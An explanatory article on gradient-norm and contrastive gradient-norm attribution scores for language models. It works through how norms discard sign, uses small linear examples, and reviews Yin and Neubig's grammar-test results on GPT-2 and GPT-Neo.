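# Gradient norm and contrastive gradient norm: attribution scores without direction

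## How a gradient becomes an importance score, and what the norm leaves out

An attribution score is a number that expresses how much a word in a language model's input mattered for the model's output. The gradient norm is one of the oldest such scores and among those that take the least computation. It measures how much the output changes when the model's internal representation of a word changes slightly. Because the norm is never negative, a word that made the model's answer more likely can get the same score as one that made it less likely. The contrastive gradient norm, which dates from 2022, applies the same formula to the difference in the model's output for two candidate answers and has the same problem.

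The score's lack of direction may not matter to someone looking for the part of a text that a model relied on, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model would have done without a given word.

### Words, logits and gradients

A language model of the GPT type takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". (Strictly, such models work on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. "Word" will do here.)

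The model first replaces each input word with a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has sixty numbers in one of the small networks described below and far more in large models. The model then does arithmetic on these lists to produce a raw score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

The gradient of the "barking" logit with respect to the embedding of "dog" is a list of rates, one for each coordinate of the embedding. Each rate is how fast the logit would change if that coordinate increased slightly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an image example. Suppose that raising one colour value of one pixel from 232 to 233, with the rest of the image unchanged, lowers the model's "cat" score from 96.5% to 96.4%. The rate of change is then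 about −0.1 percentage points per unit. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes every rate for every word with one forward and one backward pass, so gradient scores take little compute.

That still leaves a list of numbers per word, where a reader wants one number. The gradient norm is the length of the list. If the gradient for a word is g = (g₁, g₂, …, gₙ), the two usual lengths are

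- L1: ‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|
- L2: ‖g‖₂ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm, with the logit of the predicted word as the output. So does *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which accurately describes the gradient as the model's sensitivity to each input dimension, a weaker notion than contribution.

### From flowers and photographs to text

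Early work on gradient explanations kept the sign. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a two-class classifier by the gradient of the probability it gives to the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature grows, and the absolute value shows by how much. In one example, a classifier separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species in the classic data set of 150 iris flowers. Petal size is the most important feature in both comparisons, but its direction differs because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Absolute values alone would have identified petal size as important in both cases without showing this difference.

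The absolute value became standard with *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which measured how much each pixel of a photograph mattered for a class such as "dog". The paper starts from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, and takes the magnitude of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient (the first-order Taylor expansion), so the magnitudes of the derivatives measure importance there. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, and the original "saliency map" used the largest of their absolute values. The L1 sum over a word's coordinates came later.

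"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used gradient maps to find where in the picture the object was. The gradient's sign was little help for this, because an object can be darker or lighter than its background. The paper's entry in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but its network was trained without any object outlines. This is decent evidence that gradient magnitudes point to the right region, though it doesn't show whether a pixel there counts for or against the class.

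Li, Chen and colleagues applied the method to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015; later papers cite the 2016 conference version). They trained three small networks to judge the sentiment of sentences and plotted, for every word, the absolute value of the derivative with respect to each of its sixty embedding dimensions. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had high values for "hate", and the strongest network had values near zero for the other words.

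On a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of the three networks had high values in the second clause and values near zero in the first, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it classified the clause as positive with high confidence. They concluded that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may fail where a network is highly nonlinear. That is fair, but taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so the heatmap can't show whether "plot is interesting" supports the negative classification or counts against it. The test on the isolated clause suggests that it counts against it.

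For some years, researchers had no agreed way to reduce sixty values to one. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) explains that the values are pooled because people can't interpret a single embedding dimension, so separate scores for each are of little use. According to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Li and colleagues used the mean absolute value or the L1 norm, other groups used L2, and one used the plain mean. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) traces the L2 norm to work from 2016. The mean absolute value is the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions, so those two always rank words in the same order. L1 and L2 can rank them differently. If one word's gradient is (3, 0) and another's is (2, 2), their L1 norms are 3 and 4, but their L2 norms are 3 and about 2.8, so the second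 word ranks higher under L1 and lower under L2.

The gradient can be taken of either the raw class score (the logit) or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues, in a related experiment that generated images typical of a class, preferred the raw score, since a class can become more probable merely because the scores of its rivals fall. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the opposite argument, that probabilities carry information about a class's relative standing that logits lack, but adds that its authors knew of no measurement of the difference. The norm removes the gradient's sign whichever output is used.

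### Orientation and sign

Two different things disappear when a gradient becomes a norm, and it helps to keep them apart.

One thing the norm leaves out is the gradient's direction in embedding space, which is the direction in which a small change to the embedding would raise the output fastest. In Li and colleagues' network, the gradient has sixty coordinates, and the norm reduces them to one number. Flipping the sign of any of the coordinates doesn't change the L1 norm, so if all sixty are non-zero, 2⁶⁰ sign patterns (about a billion billion) give the same score.

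The norm also leaves out the sign of the word's effect, which is whether the word raises or lowers the logit. Even the full gradient does not contain this sign, because the sign also depends on the word's embedding. In a linear model, for example, a word with gradient (−2, 1) contributes −2 to the output if its embedding is (1, 0) and +1 if its embedding is (0, 1). Finding the sign requires both the gradient and something to compare the word with, usually a zero vector in its place. Gradient × input makes this comparison by multiplying the gradient and the embedding coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results.

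If black counts as zero, the sign of a grey pixel's derivative is also the sign of the pixel's effect relative to black, because the pixel has only one derivative and its value is never negative. A word's embedding has many coordinates, and they can be negative, so keeping the signs of the derivatives while pooling them is not enough to recover the sign of the word's effect. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* offers the plain sum of a word's derivatives as one option, and this sum can be positive or negative. But it describes what happens when every coordinate increases by the same amount, a change with no particular relation to the word. For the gradient (−2, 1) and the embedding (0, 1), the sum is −1, although the word contributes +1.

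Gradient × input can give a word a signed score, but the sign is sometimes discarded. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, offers the L2 norm of the gradient and gradient × input as two ways to score a word, and takes the absolute value of the second.

### The norm as the largest possible movement

You can't work out the sign from the norm alone. A short argument shows why, and also shows what the norm measures.

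Keep all the other words fixed and change one word's embedding by a small vector d. To first order, the output moves by

g·d = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

This is an approximation for small d, and it is exact if the model is linear. To find the change d that moves the output the most, we have to limit the size of d, because doubling d doubles the movement. The kind of limit we choose determines which norm we get.

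Suppose no coordinate may move by more than ε. The output then increases most when every coordinate moves by the full ε, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative. Each coordinate adds ε|gₖ| to the output, for a total of ε‖g‖₁. The L1 norm therefore corresponds to a limit on the largest coordinate of the change.

Suppose instead that the Euclidean length of d may not exceed ε. The best move is then straight along the gradient, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it gains ε‖g‖₂. So the L2 norm belongs to a limit on Euclidean length. (Simonyan and colleagues' maximum over colour channels fits the scheme too. It belongs to a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, where the best one can do is to spend the whole allowance on the most sensitive channel.)

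All of these limits are symmetric, so if they allow a change d, they also allow −d, which moves the output by −(g·d), equally far in the other direction. The largest rise that changing the word can produce is therefore the same size as the largest fall, and both equal ε times the norm. A word with gradient g and a word with gradient −g have the same norm, so the norm alone can't distinguish them.

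Knowing a word's embedding in addition to its gradient norm does not help much. In a linear model, the absolute value of the word's contribution is at most the L1 norm of its gradient times the largest absolute coordinate of its embedding, so the contribution could still be positive or negative.

### Three words

One example is a small linear model with three input words, each with a two-dimensional embedding. Its logit for the target word (the word whose prediction we want to explain) is the sum of the three words' gradient-embedding dot products, with no constant term. The gradients are the model's weights, so they don't depend on the input.

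| Word | Embedding | Target gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Contribution to the logit | Logit without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.24 | +3 | 0 |
| Two | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | 3 | 2.24 | −2 | 5 |
| Three | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | +2 | 1 |

The contributions add up to the logit: 3 − 2 + 2 = 3. The last column shows the logit after replacing a word's embedding with zeros.

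Words one and two tie on both norms, even though removing word one lowers the logit from 3 to 0 and removing word two raises it to 5. The largest-movement argument explains the tie. If each coordinate can change by at most 0.1, adding (0.1, 0.1) to word one or (−0.1, 0.1) to word two raises the logit by 0.3. The change to word one strengthens its existing vector, while the change to word two cancels part of it.

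The norm also ranks the three words incorrectly. Word three has the highest score but contributes less than word one. Half of its sensitivity lies in the second coordinate, where its embedding is zero, so that coordinate currently contributes nothing, even though the model would react strongly to a change in it. This error comes from losing the gradient's orientation rather than the sign, because without the orientation one cannot check whether the gradient and the embedding line up.

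Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same gap with an investment example. Someone's capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second is the better place for the next dollar because its rate is much higher. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Ancona and colleagues call scores based on the rates "local" and scores based on the amounts contributed "global", and they count saliency maps as local. They argue that an explanation usually calls for global scores.

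### Disagreement over the sign

Some researchers think the sign is worth keeping for images too. In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) split the usual saliency map into one map for pixels with positive gradients and one for pixels with negative gradients. They then blackened pixels in order of importance, plotted how often the network's prediction stayed the same, and measured the area under each curve. A lower area means the prediction changed sooner. For a small network on CIFAR-10 images, the area was 0.23 with the ordinary map and 0.14 with the positive one. For ConvNeXt, a much stronger network, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.49 with the ordinary map and 0.37 with the positive one. Turning pixels white in the order given by the negative map produced similar gains.

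The comparison is slightly biased, because turning a pixel black should hurt performance where the gradient is positive, and the ordinary map mixes pixels with positive and negative gradients. Still, it confirms that the sign helps predict what an intervention will do, even for changes much larger than the tiny ones for which the gradient is exact.

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, argue for using the gradient's magnitude. They report that earlier authors treated negative gradients in three incompatible ways: as evidence for other classes or mere noise, as something whose meaning depends on the data set, or as a mark of importance for the class being explained. They take the third view. Their method repeatedly adds random noise to an image, averages the absolute gradients, and gives less weight to pixels whose gradient varies little. In their tests on three image data sets,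 it did better than seven other gradient-based methods, partly on a measure they designed. That measure gives a higher score to maps whose values are concentrated on the region from which the network can recognise the object. Like Simonyan and colleagues' challenge entry, it tests location, and a method can do very well on it without using sign. Huang and Liu's results are compatible with those of Llorente and colleagues.

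Mucsányi and colleagues note that saliency maps count negative influences as contributions, that methods differ in whether they do this, and that there is no "good" answer. This seems right for someone who only wants to see where a network is sensitive. It is harder to accept for someone comparing methods by what happens when features are removed, as Ancona and colleagues set out to do. They excluded absolute-value saliency from their comparison, arguing that the absolute value prevents one from detecting positive and negative evidence in the input.

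Their main test all but requires signed scores, because it compares the sum of a group of features' scores with the drop in the output when that group is removed. In the three-word model, removing words one and two lowers the logit from 3 to 2, a drop of 1. The signed contributions sum to 3 − 2 = 1, which matches the drop, but the L1 norms sum to 6. A sum of norms can also never be negative, so it cannot match any case in which removing words raises the output. This happens in real networks too. When Ancona and colleagues removed the pixels that counted as negative evidence in a digit-recognition network, the output for the target class went up.

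The methods kept in the comparison all gave signed scores, but the signs were not always reliable. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, every gradient-based method predicted the sign of the effect with low accuracy.

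## Why "barking" and not "crying": the contrastive gradient norm

When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", a score such as gradient × input usually puts the most weight on "from". This is reasonable because "stop the dog from" needs an "-ing" verb after it, but "from" doesn't explain why the model prefers "barking" to "crying" or "walking", which also end in "-ing".

Yin and Neubig attribute this to how much a language model has to get right with a single word. A sentiment classifier picks from a few labels, while GPT-2 picks from tens of thousands of words. The logit of "barking" depends on whether the sentence needs a verb, and on which form and meaning the verb should have. For other words, it also matters whether the sentence needs a singular or a plural. A score computed from a single logit mixes the evidence on all these points, and the strongest evidence, here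 the grammar, can obscure the rest.

The remedy is to name an alternative. Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", because crying isn't typical of dogs. Asking why it chose "barking" instead of "walking" highlights "stop", because people mostly stop things they object to. The heatmaps for these examples use red for words that raise the probability and blue for words that lower it, so they come from a signed score. The contrastive gradient norm, from the same paper, addresses the same kind of question but doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the probability.

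### Fact and foil

Yin and Neubig took the idea from a 1990 paper by the philosopher Peter Lipton. In a later paper, *Making a Difference*, Lipton starts from the observation that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" Philosophers call the "this" the fact and the "that" the foil, and the right answer changes with the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. But it doesn't explain why India had a famine when another drought-stricken country did not. The answer to that question may be that India's government failed to stock food.

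Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart for the foil. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. He went partly because he had good friends at Monash, but he had good friends at Oxford too, so the friends don't explain the choice. An invitation from Monash explains it, provided that Oxford didn't also invite him. In the prompt about the dog, "from" supports "crying" as well as "barking", so it doesn't explain the choice between them either.

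Lipton left open what an explanation needs when the fact and foil differ in several ways and some of those differences work against each other. This is probably the normal case in a language model, where some words in a prompt favour the target, others favour the foil, and the model's choice depends on the balance.

### From two logits to one number

To turn the question into a formula, write z_t for the target's logit and z_f for the foil's. The quantity to explain is the target's lead, z_t − z_f. Softmax makes each word's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so

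p_t / p_f = e^(z_t − z_f)

and the lead is the logarithm of the odds between the two words. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use the same difference to study the mistakes of small open models, and they analyse only cases in which the wrong word leads the right one by more than 1. At a lead of 1 the model finds the wrong word about 2.7 times as likely.

The next step is to differentiate the lead with respect to one input word's embedding. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so the contrastive gradient is

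g\* = g_t − g_f

where g_t and g_f are the gradients of the two logits. Yin and Neubig again take the L1 norm:

‖g\*‖₁ = |g_t1 − g_f1| + |g_t2 − g_f2| + … + |g_tn − g_fn|

The contrastive score needs only one backward pass, from the lead, so it takes about as much computation as the plain score. The earlier argument about the largest possible movement also applies, with the target's lead in place of its logit.

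We only need to add a second set of gradients, for a foil, to the three-word linear model from the previous section. The target's logit is 3 and the foil's is 2, so the target's lead is 1.

| Word | Embedding | Target gradient | Foil gradient | Difference | Contrastive L1 norm | Contribution to the lead | Lead without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | +2 | −1 |
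| Two | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Three | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### What the subtraction removes

Word three had the highest plain norm of the three, 4, but its contrastive norm is 0. That is correct for this question, because the word adds 2 to both logits and leaves the target's lead at 1. The main attraction of the contrastive norm is that the subtraction cancels the effect of a word that affects target and foil in the same way, as "from" roughly does for "barking" and "crying".

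However, the contrastive norm cancels shared gradients, not shared contributions. Suppose a word with embedding (1, 1) has target gradient (2, 0) and foil gradient (0, 2). It adds 2 to each logit, so it has no effect on the target's lead, and contrastive gradient × input gives it 0. But the gradient difference is (2, −2), so the contrastive norm is 4, twice the plain norm for either word. Shared evidence disappears from the norm only if it affects both logits through the same coordinates. With hundreds of coordinates per word, small mismatches can add up, because the norm counts each one as positive.

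The subtraction also removes a part of the gradient that has no bearing on the model's behaviour. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) starts from the fact that softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit multiplies each e^z by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each single logit changes by the gradient of the added function, which can be anything.

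In the three-word model, one such function is the dot product of (−2, −1) with the embedding of word one. Adding it to all the logits changes no probability, but it changes word one's target gradient from (2, 1) to (0, 0), so the plain norm falls from 3 to 0 and the word seems not to matter. Its foil gradient changes from (1, 0) to (−1, −1), so the difference is still (1, 1) and the contrastive norm is still 2.

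Language models have a built-in source of such common terms. Tan and colleagues write each logit as the dot product of the model's final hidden state (the list of numbers it predicts from) with a fixed vector for the candidate word. If these fixed vectors share a part, it adds the same amount to every logit. The lead depends only on the difference between two of the vectors, so the shared part cancels.

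Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. This is logically true, but they also ask why such gradients look sensible in ordinary networks. They conjecture that training makes each logit reflect, as a by-product, how typical the input is of the class. The gradient maps improved when they trained image networks to strengthen this link and got worse when they weakened it. If they are right, the gradient of a single logit does carry information, but some of it is about what the inputs look like rather than why the model preferred one class to another.

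Someone can also exploit the freedom on purpose. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a standard image classifier, that gives the same probabilities as the original. Heatmaps computed from its logits highlight the upper left corner largely regardless of the class, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities are unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two training runs without any tampering could in principle end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. Neither the algebra nor a deliberately altered network shows how often that happens in practice.

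### A contrast with every other word at once

There is another way to get rid of the common term, which needs no foil. It is to take the gradient of the target's log-probability instead of its logit. Since

log p_t = z_t − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … )

the gradient is

∇ log p_t = g_t − (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … )

This is the target's gradient minus an average over the whole vocabulary, in which each word counts in proportion to its probability. The average includes the target itself. Taking the target out of it gives

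∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) × (g_t − average gradient of the other words)

with the other words' probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. So the log-probability already contrasts the target with its rivals, and the likeliest rivals count most. If the rivals that GPT-2 takes seriously after "Can you stop the dog from" are nearly all "-ing" verbs, much of the evidence for "-ing" should cancel here as well. But the average blends "crying" with "walking" and everything else, and someone who wants to know specifically what "stop" or "dog" contributed still needs to name a foil.

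In the same year as Yin and Neubig, Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, worked out this weighted version for image classifiers. They compared it with two simpler contrasts, one that subtracts the average of all the other classes and one that subtracts only the second most likely class, which is the contrastive gradient with that class as foil. They also showed that if a two-class network has a single output, its gradient is already contrastive, because that output acts as the difference between two logits. The gradients that Baehrens and colleagues computed in 2009 from the probability of the positive class were therefore contrastive too.

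One of their experiments tests whether the choice matters. It changes each pixel of a photograph very slightly, in the direction given by the sign of the pixel's score, and records the effect on the target class. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated it on nine networks, with no pixel changing by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following either the single-logit gradient or the plain-average contrast raised the target's logit. These two barely differ, because the average gives each of the many rival classes a tiny weight. Following the weighted or the runner-up contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy. For images at least, these results measure the difference between logit and probability that *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* could not find in 2021.

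The contrast makes a bigger difference when two classes look alike. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network gave a photograph of an albatross a 22% probability of being a "black-footed albatross" and 73% of being a "northern fulmar". They scored the photograph's regions for "albatross" with GradCAM, a widely used heatmap method that combines a network's internal activations with their gradients, and blurred the regions with negative scores. Blurring evidence against a class should raise its probability, but the albatross probability fell to about 1%. This happened because most of the bird was evidence for both classes, but stronger evidence for the fulmar. When they instead blurred the regions that the contrastive version of GradCAM scored negative, the albatross probability rose to 84%.

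Eriksson and colleagues also found this pattern on average over bird photographs with two plausible classes. The second most likely class started with 28.8% of the top two classes' combined probability. When they kept only the regions that counted for it and blurred the rest, its share rose to 46.1% with ordinary GradCAM and 75.9% with the contrastive version. Keeping only the regions that counted against it should have lowered its share, but the share rose to 40.2% with ordinary GradCAM and fell, to 19.9%, only with the contrastive version.

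These results are good evidence for contrasting, but they don't apply to the contrastive norm. Both experiments separate pixels or regions with positive scores from those with negative scores, so neither could be run with a norm, which is never negative.

The gradient of the log-probability includes a factor of 1 − p_t, a drawback that the lead between two words does not have. When the model is 99% sure of the target, this factor shrinks every gradient to a hundredth of its size. That doesn't affect the ranking of words within one prompt, since all their gradients shrink alike, but it can matter a great deal when someone pools scores from different predictions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* for a related problem, tracing a model's answer back to the training documents that influenced it. The gradients there are with respect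 to the model's weights, but the factor is the same.

In one of their set-ups, with fifty relevant documents per fact and many misleading ones, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the relevant documents. Switching to the log-odds of the target against all other words, which removes the factor, raised this to 35%. Also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

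### The same answer to opposite questions

Swapping target and foil turns g_t − g_f into g_f − g_t, which flips the sign of every coordinate but leaves its absolute value unchanged. The contrastive gradient norm therefore gives each word of the prompt the same score for "Why 'barking' instead of 'crying'?" as for "Why 'crying' instead of 'barking'?" The same is true of the L2 norm.

Swapping the two answers flips the sign of every value in a signed score. Eriksson and colleagues noticed this in the runner-up contrast, where the maps for the two most likely classes were each other's inverse. Had they taken absolute values, the two maps would have been identical. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the answers HIGH and LOW, using a score that multiplies gradients by activations. A positive value means that part of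 the prompt counts towards HIGH, and a negative value means it counts towards LOW. A norm would show only which parts of the prompt the choice was sensitive to, which is much less useful to someone checking why a model rated a patient's risk too low.

The symmetry isn't absurd in itself. Lipton points out that anyone who asks "Why this rather than that?" assumes that the first happened and the second did not. The reader already knows which word the model chose, and that choice depended on the same words whichever way the question is asked. The sign may be unnecessary for finding those words, and in Yin and Neubig's grammar tests the contrastive norm on the whole did slightly better than the plain one.

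But to explain the choice, we have to cite something that favoured it. In one of Lipton's examples, Johnson's steroids explain why he beat Christie in a race, provided that Christie took none. If Christie alone had taken steroids, they would make Johnson's win harder to explain. Word two in the table is like Christie's steroids, because it reduces the target's lead by 1 and the target wins in spite of it. Yet its contrastive norm is 2, the same as that of word one, and the foil would have won without word one.

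This conflicts with Yin and Neubig's description of their score as a measure of how much a word influences the model to raise the target's probability while lowering the foil's. The description is wrong for word two, which favours the foil. It also goes too far for word one, which does help the target, because the target's lead can grow without the foil becoming less likely. Word one adds 3 to the target's logit and 1 to the foil's. If the vocabulary contains 55 other words, each with a logit of 0, then including word one raises the target's probability from 1.7% to 24.4% and the foil's from 4.6% to 9.0%, while the other words become less likely.

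More accurately, the contrastive norm measures how strongly the lead can respond to a small change in the word's embedding. Yin and Neubig were at least partly aware of the limitation, since they left both norms out of their user study for giving no information about direction.

### Subtracting the norms instead

Subtracting the foil's gradient norm from the target's gives a score with a sign, but it generally doesn't equal the contrastive gradient norm, which is the norm of g_t − g_f. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) defines contrastive scores in general as the target's score minus the foil's. That formula is right for erasure and for gradient × input. For gradient × input, it holds because the dot product of g_t − g_f with the embedding equals the difference of the two dot products.

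For norms it fails, since the length of a difference is not the difference of the lengths:

‖g_t − g_f‖ ≠ ‖g_t‖ − ‖g_f‖ in general

In the three-word model, the plain L1 norms are 3, 3 and 4 for the target and 1, 1 and 2 + 2 = 4 for the foil. Subtracting the foil's norms from the target's gives 2, 2 and 0. These happen to equal the contrastive norms, but a difference of norms can be negative, and swapping target and foil reverses its sign. The sign only shows which of the two logits is more sensitive to the word. Word two contributes −1 to the lead, even though a reader would naturally take its score of +2 as support for the target.

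The two formulas give different results for a word with embedding (1, 0), target gradient (1, 0) and foil gradient (−1, 0). This word raises the target's logit by 1 and lowers the foil's by 1, which is the kind of evidence a contrastive explanation is supposed to find. The contrastive norm is 2, but the difference between the plain norms is 0 because both are 1.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use Yin and Neubig's code to compute the norm of the difference, in an L1 and an L2 version, and they write out those formulas correctly a few lines further down. Their gradient norm results are therefore for the contrastive norm as Yin and Neubig defined it, which the general formula does not describe.

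They also reverse target and foil when they describe contrastive scores as measuring which parts of the input make the foil more likely and the target less likely. This may come from Yin and Neubig's description of erasure, where *removing* a word has this effect. The reversed description gets every sign wrong for gradient × input, but it is no worse than the original for the contrastive norm, which stays the same when target and foil are swapped.

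The general formula also doesn't describe how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compute contrastive scores for two other methods in their comparison, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. They divide the target's scores by their overall L2 norm, do the same for the foil's, and then subtract. This puts the two sets of scores on a common scale, but shared evidence may no longer cancel. The three words contribute 3, −2 and 2 to the target's logit and 1, −1 and 2 to the foil's. After rescaling, the differences are about 0.32, −0.08 and −0.33. Word three, which contributes equally to both logits, now appears to be the strongest evidence for the foil.

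## Grammar tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

To test whether the contrast helps, Yin and Neubig used grammar prompts, for which they knew in advance which word should matter. For example, after "Katherine can't help", English allows "herself" but not "himself" because of the word "Katherine". A good explanation of why a model assigns a higher probability to "herself" than to "himself" should therefore give "Katherine" a high score.

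They ran the test in 2022 on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which they reported had 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters. Both are far behind current models, so the numbers below may not carry over to those.

### Sentence pairs and deciding words

The sentences come from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ as little as possible. A program generated the pairs from templates that linguists wrote. Twenty people then judged five pairs from every set, and the majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

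A contrastive score needs one prompt with two possible continuations, so only pairs that are identical up to the differing word will do. The text of the paper gives the number of sets as 12, but the preprint and the published version both list results for 11. For each kind of grammar, Yin and Neubig wrote a rule by which language-processing software could find the deciding word:

- **Pronouns.** "Many teenagers were helping" continues with "themselves", not "herself". The rule marks every word that refers to the same people as the pronoun.
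- **Verbs that need a living agent.** "Amanda was respected by some" continues with "waitresses", not "picture". The rule marks "respected".
- **Determiners.** "Phillip was lifting this" continues with "mouse", not "mice". The rule marks "this". Two of the four determiner sets put an adjective before the noun, as in "those lucky guys".
- **"Ever".** "Even these trucks have" continues with "often", not "ever". The rule marks "Even".
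- **Subjects and verbs.** "A sketch of lights" continues with "doesn't", not "don't". The rule marks "sketch".

The rule for "ever" looks like a mistake. Warstadt and colleagues explain that "ever" belongs to a group of words that can appear only in certain contexts, such as after a negation or "only". The sentence about the trucks has no such context and would still be wrong without "Even", so a score that ranks "Even" first does not show why "ever" is unacceptable.

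### Three ways to grade a score

Suppose a score gives the words of "Tracy praises those lucky" the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and the deciding word is "those". Yin and Neubig graded such a result in three ways.

The dot product is the sum of the marked words' scores, here 0.2. The published values are consistent with scores first scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. For a norm, the dot product is then the share of the total score that falls on the marked words.

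"Probes needed" is the number of words one has to check, from the highest score down, before reaching a marked one, so lower is better. The published values evidently count from 0, since some are as low as 0.03. In the example, two other words come first, so the value is 2.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is 1 divided by the rank of the first marked word, here 1/3, averaged over all sentences. A higher MRR is better.

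For comparison, they also graded random scores, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This baseline does surprisingly well because the prompts are short. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, gives the average BLiMP sentence as under ten tokens, and the prompt is only the part before the differing word. With six words, one of them marked, a random order has an expected MRR of

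(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 6 ≈ 0.41

which is almost exactly the random result for determiners followed by an adjective. In "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", the prompt is just "Jeffrey", and every possible score gets full marks.

### The results, set by set

The table gives the MRR of both norms in each set. Distance is the average number of tokens from the deciding word to the predicted one.

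| Set | Distance | GPT-2: random | GPT-2: plain | GPT-2: contrastive | GPT-Neo: random | GPT-Neo: plain | GPT-Neo: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.809 | 0.762 | 0.622 | 0.815 |
| Pronoun number | 2.90 | 0.741 | 0.512 | 0.677 | 0.756 | 0.639 | 0.763 |
| Living agent | 3.27 | 0.378 | 0.699 | 0.749 | 0.379 | 0.727 | 0.721 |
| Determiner, regular noun | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.598 | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.287 | 0.302 |
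| Determiner, irregular noun | 1.00 | 0.437 | 0.616 | 0.380 | 0.456 | 0.324 | 0.310 |
| Determiner, adjective, regular noun | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.405 | 0.230 | 0.245 |
| Determiner, adjective, irregular noun | 2.07 | 0.401 | 0.240 | 0.256 | 0.392 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| "Ever" | 3.19 | 0.604 | 0.510 | 0.787 | 0.632 | 0.778 | 0.812 |
| Subject and verb, other noun between | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.463 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
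| Subject and verb, irregular plural | 1.11 | 0.760 | 0.917 | 0.843 | 0.769 | 0.860 | 0.817 |
| Subject and verb, regular plural | 1.13 | 0.853 | 0.946 | 0.909 | 0.849 | 0.906 | 0.898 |

On GPT-2, the contrast raises the MRR in seven sets and lowers it in four. The largest gain is for pronoun gender, where the MRR rises from 0.478, far below random, to 0.809. The MRR for pronoun number also rises but is still below random. On GPT-Neo, the contrast raises the MRR in six sets and lowers it in five, mostly by small amounts.

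The average gain is about 0.03 on both models. Leaving out the questionable "ever" set reduces it to 0.009 on GPT-2 but makes almost no difference on GPT-Neo. The contrastive norm beats random scores in six of the eleven sets on GPT-2 and seven on GPT-Neo. Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations as a group match the grammatical evidence better than plain ones and mostly beat random scores. This holds for the averages, but the margin is small for the norm.

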